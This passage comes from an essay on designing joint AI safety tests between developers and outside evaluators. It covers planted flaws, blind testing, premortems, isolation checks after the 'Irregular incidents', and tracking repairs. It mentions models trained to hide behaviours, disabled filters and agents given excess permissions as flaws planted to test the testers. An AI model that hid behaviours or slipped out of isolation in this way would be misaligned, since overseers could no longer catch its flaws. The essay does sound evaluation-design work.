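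The comparison with forensics is limited because the way a developer trained its monitor is relevant to whether the monitor will fail, whereas a suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. Developers should therefore delay sharing this kind of information rather than withhold it, and should immediately share anything that affects safety.

The delay will cause evaluators to rediscover some known flaws, but this repeated work shows how good their search was. If they find nine of the 15 flaws on the developer's list without having seen it, they have probably found about 60% of flaws of that kind.

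### Planting flaws

Airports plant threats to keep baggage screeners alert. A system called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was not real. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

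Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary screens, or put a short run of frequent targets in the middle, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. They almost never reported a T that wasn't there.

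The benefit was narrow, though. When students had to look for both T and O, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than it helped them find Os. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew students' attention to similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. The flaws planted in a joint test therefore need to be varied, because planting ten versions of one jailbreak might make testers better at spotting that jailbreak but no better at noticing a faulty permission.

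Planting targets also takes time that could be used for other work. In an experiment modelled on cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted targets did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that screeners detected more threats at airports with threat image projection than at those without it, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

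Planted flaws can also measure how well people work when they don't know they're being tested. Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, which may make them look more accurate than they are, as *Blind testing in firearms* points out. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues describe, laboratories made more false matches and missed more true ones on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests.

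Since 2015, the Houston laboratory has mixed invented cases into its normal work. A quality division that reports directly to senior management prepares most of them, using fake names, plausible addresses and the same packaging as the local police. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of the 973 samples submitted and recognised only 51 as tests.

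The laboratory's experience also shows that such tests can be hard to score. A planted fingerprint may not show up however well the examiner works, so the laboratory gives credit for using the right sequence of techniques. Testers of an AI model have the same problem when a planted flaw produces a harmful answer only once in 50 tries. Missing the flaw is an oversight if the tester never tried the right prompt, but bad luck if the tester ran it ten times and saw nothing.

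The organisers of a joint test should decide beforehand whether an answer of "possibly a problem" counts as finding a planted flaw. Between December 2015 and June 2021, Houston's firearms examiners completed 51 blind cases without an unsatisfactory result, but they called 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though each had a definite answer.

Organisers could plant several kinds of flaw in an AI system. They could train a copy of the model to hide a behaviour, as in auditing games. They could also switch off a filter for one language, give an agent a permission it shouldn't have, or put harmful conversations among those an AI grader has passed as safe. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work, but haven't tried it.

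Realistic flaws take skilled people time to build, and someone has to make sure that none of them reaches the public product. Unrealistic flaws are of little use. When screeners rated a sample of images used in threat image projection, they found visual faults in 24% of them. Planted flaws may also make testers too suspicious. Of the seven remedies in Wolfe's series, only short runs of frequent targets helped people find rare targets, but they also produced more false alarms. Including some systems known to be harmless would show whether testers were raising more false alarms.

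### Imagining that the test has failed

Before a test begins, both teams can imagine that it is over and that it wrongly found nothing serious. Each person then writes down how that happened. One may suggest that the AI grader passed every answer in Welsh, and another that the testers' accounts had a setting that ordinary customers don't have. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized this exercise as the "pre-mortem".

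The premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than as possible. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future mattered less. Nobody could check whether the extra reasons were correct, so the study doesn't show that premortems predict real failures.

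The experiment with groups that imagined a failed hiring decision is closer to a joint test, and its results were more encouraging. The exercise takes only about an hour, so it is worth trying even without strong evidence. But teams with the same assumptions will imagine the same failures. If the developer and the evaluator write their lists of possible failures separately, they can start by investigating any failure that appears on only one list.

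### Someone to answer for isolation

A joint test could make one named person responsible for checking that the test machines are offline. In the Irregular incidents, no one was clearly responsible for this. Before the first run and after every change to the set-up, the named person would try to reach an outside website from each machine. They would also watch outgoing traffic, sign a dated record of each check, and have the authority to stop the test.

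The evidence for this comes mostly from the incidents. A person with sole responsibility could still become complacent, because open connections are rare. After 60 checks that found nothing, she may run the next one carelessly or skip it. A colleague could occasionally open a monitored connection to a harmless server to see whether she notices. The checks would delay the start of a test, which matters when an evaluator has only two or three days to run it, but they would take much less time than investigating a break-in.

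### Publishing dissent and following up repairs

Evaluators who record a flaw honestly may still lose the argument about how serious it is. If the two sides must publish one agreed conclusion, readers never learn that they disagreed. Publishing separate conclusions avoids this, as when METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold.

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to have a set time to dispute a finding, a panel of other evaluators to consider technical disputes, and any unresolved issue to stay visible in the record. Because these disagreements are real, they are more useful than objections from someone assigned to play devil's advocate. But a right to dissent does little for an evaluator who fears losing access, unless the developer also has no control over evaluators' pay and selection. Publishing every disagreement would also make the important ones harder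 to find. The teams could publish only disputes that affect a risk rating or a decision to release the model.

A finding also has no effect if nobody acts on it, as happened with the FAA's red team. The usual remedy is to list each finding with an owner, a deadline and the result of a retest. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators check that the repair works and hasn't caused a related problem. Suppose a developer marks 27 of 30 findings as repaired, but new versions of the attack still succeed against nine of them. The developer has fixed 18 findings, or 60%, while a count of closed items would show 90%.

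Retesting takes place weeks after the main test, when the evaluator may have moved on to other work, so the original agreement needs to include funding or reserved time for it. Follow-up may also keep testers attentive, since those who never hear what happened to their findings have less reason to look hard next time.

### A two-week joint test

A developer and an outside evaluator could combine these measures in ten working days. A control lead from neither team would run the test, much as a control team runs the secret phase of a bank test.

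| Working days | What happens | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The control lead freezes the version, checks isolation and plants 20 flaws. Everyone writes down how the test might fail. | The planted flaws, from both teams |
| 1–5 | The teams search separately, and each tester logs findings alone. | The developer's list of known flaws, from the evaluator; each team's findings, from the other |
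| 6 | The teams seal their findings, then pool them. The control lead reveals the planted flaws. | The developer's severity ratings, until the evaluator has recorded its own |
| 7–9 | The teams follow up leads together, with help from the developer's engineers. | Nothing the evaluator needs |
| 10 | The evaluator writes its final report, and the developer writes a response. | Each draft, from the other side |

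Any redactions would come after the evaluator had finished its report, and the control lead would keep the full text. The developer would wait until after the test to make repairs, so that both teams searched the same system. The evaluator would return a month later to test the repairs.

Suppose that by the pooling day the teams have found 14 of the 20 planted flaws, or 70%, along with 35 real ones. If they found real flaws at the same rate, then:

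Estimated real flaws = 35 / (14/20) = 50

About 15 real flaws would remain. The control lead could also show the teams the six planted flaws they missed, since feedback on missed targets seemed to help in Becker and colleagues' experiments. At least one tester should then keep searching for other kinds of flaws, because otherwise the teams may spend the whole joint phase looking for flaws like those six.

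The estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. If the teams found 70% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, there are about 88 real flaws and 53 remain. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the control lead can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of, and so it leaves out attacks that nobody has imagined.

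Planting flaws of different difficulty helps a little. Suppose the teams found all ten obvious planted flaws but only four of the ten subtle ones. If 15 of the 35 real flaws they found were obvious and 20 were subtle, the estimate becomes 15 obvious flaws plus 50 subtle ones, for a total of 65. That leaves 30 undiscovered, twice as many as the simple calculation gives.

Twenty planted flaws is also a small sample. Finding 14 of them is compatible with a true success rate from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real flaws between about 40 and 77. An honest report would include that range and describe how the control lead chose the planted flaws. It could also compare the result with a capture–recapture estimate from the two teams' separate lists.

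In the table below, "moderate" evidence means controlled studies in other fields, and "weak" evidence means case histories, incident reports or studies that measured something only loosely related.

| Measure | Main failure addressed | Strength of evidence | Tried in AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search before pooling | Shared misses | Moderate | Partly, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models |
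| Sealed first findings | Shared misses, muted findings | Moderate for shared misses, weak for muted findings | Partly, when METR published reviews of both versions of a risk report |
| Context in stages | Shared misses | Moderate | Partly, in auditing games |
| Planted flaws | Slack attention | Moderate for flaws like the planted ones, weak for others | Yes, in auditing games, but in no known joint test |
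| Imagining failure in advance | Shared misses, slack attention | Weak to moderate | No known case |
| Named person for isolation | Slack attention | Weak | No known case |
| Published dissent | Muted findings | Weak | Yes, by METR |
| Tracking and retesting repairs | Muted findings | Weak | Partly, when UK AISI retested OpenAI's safeguards |
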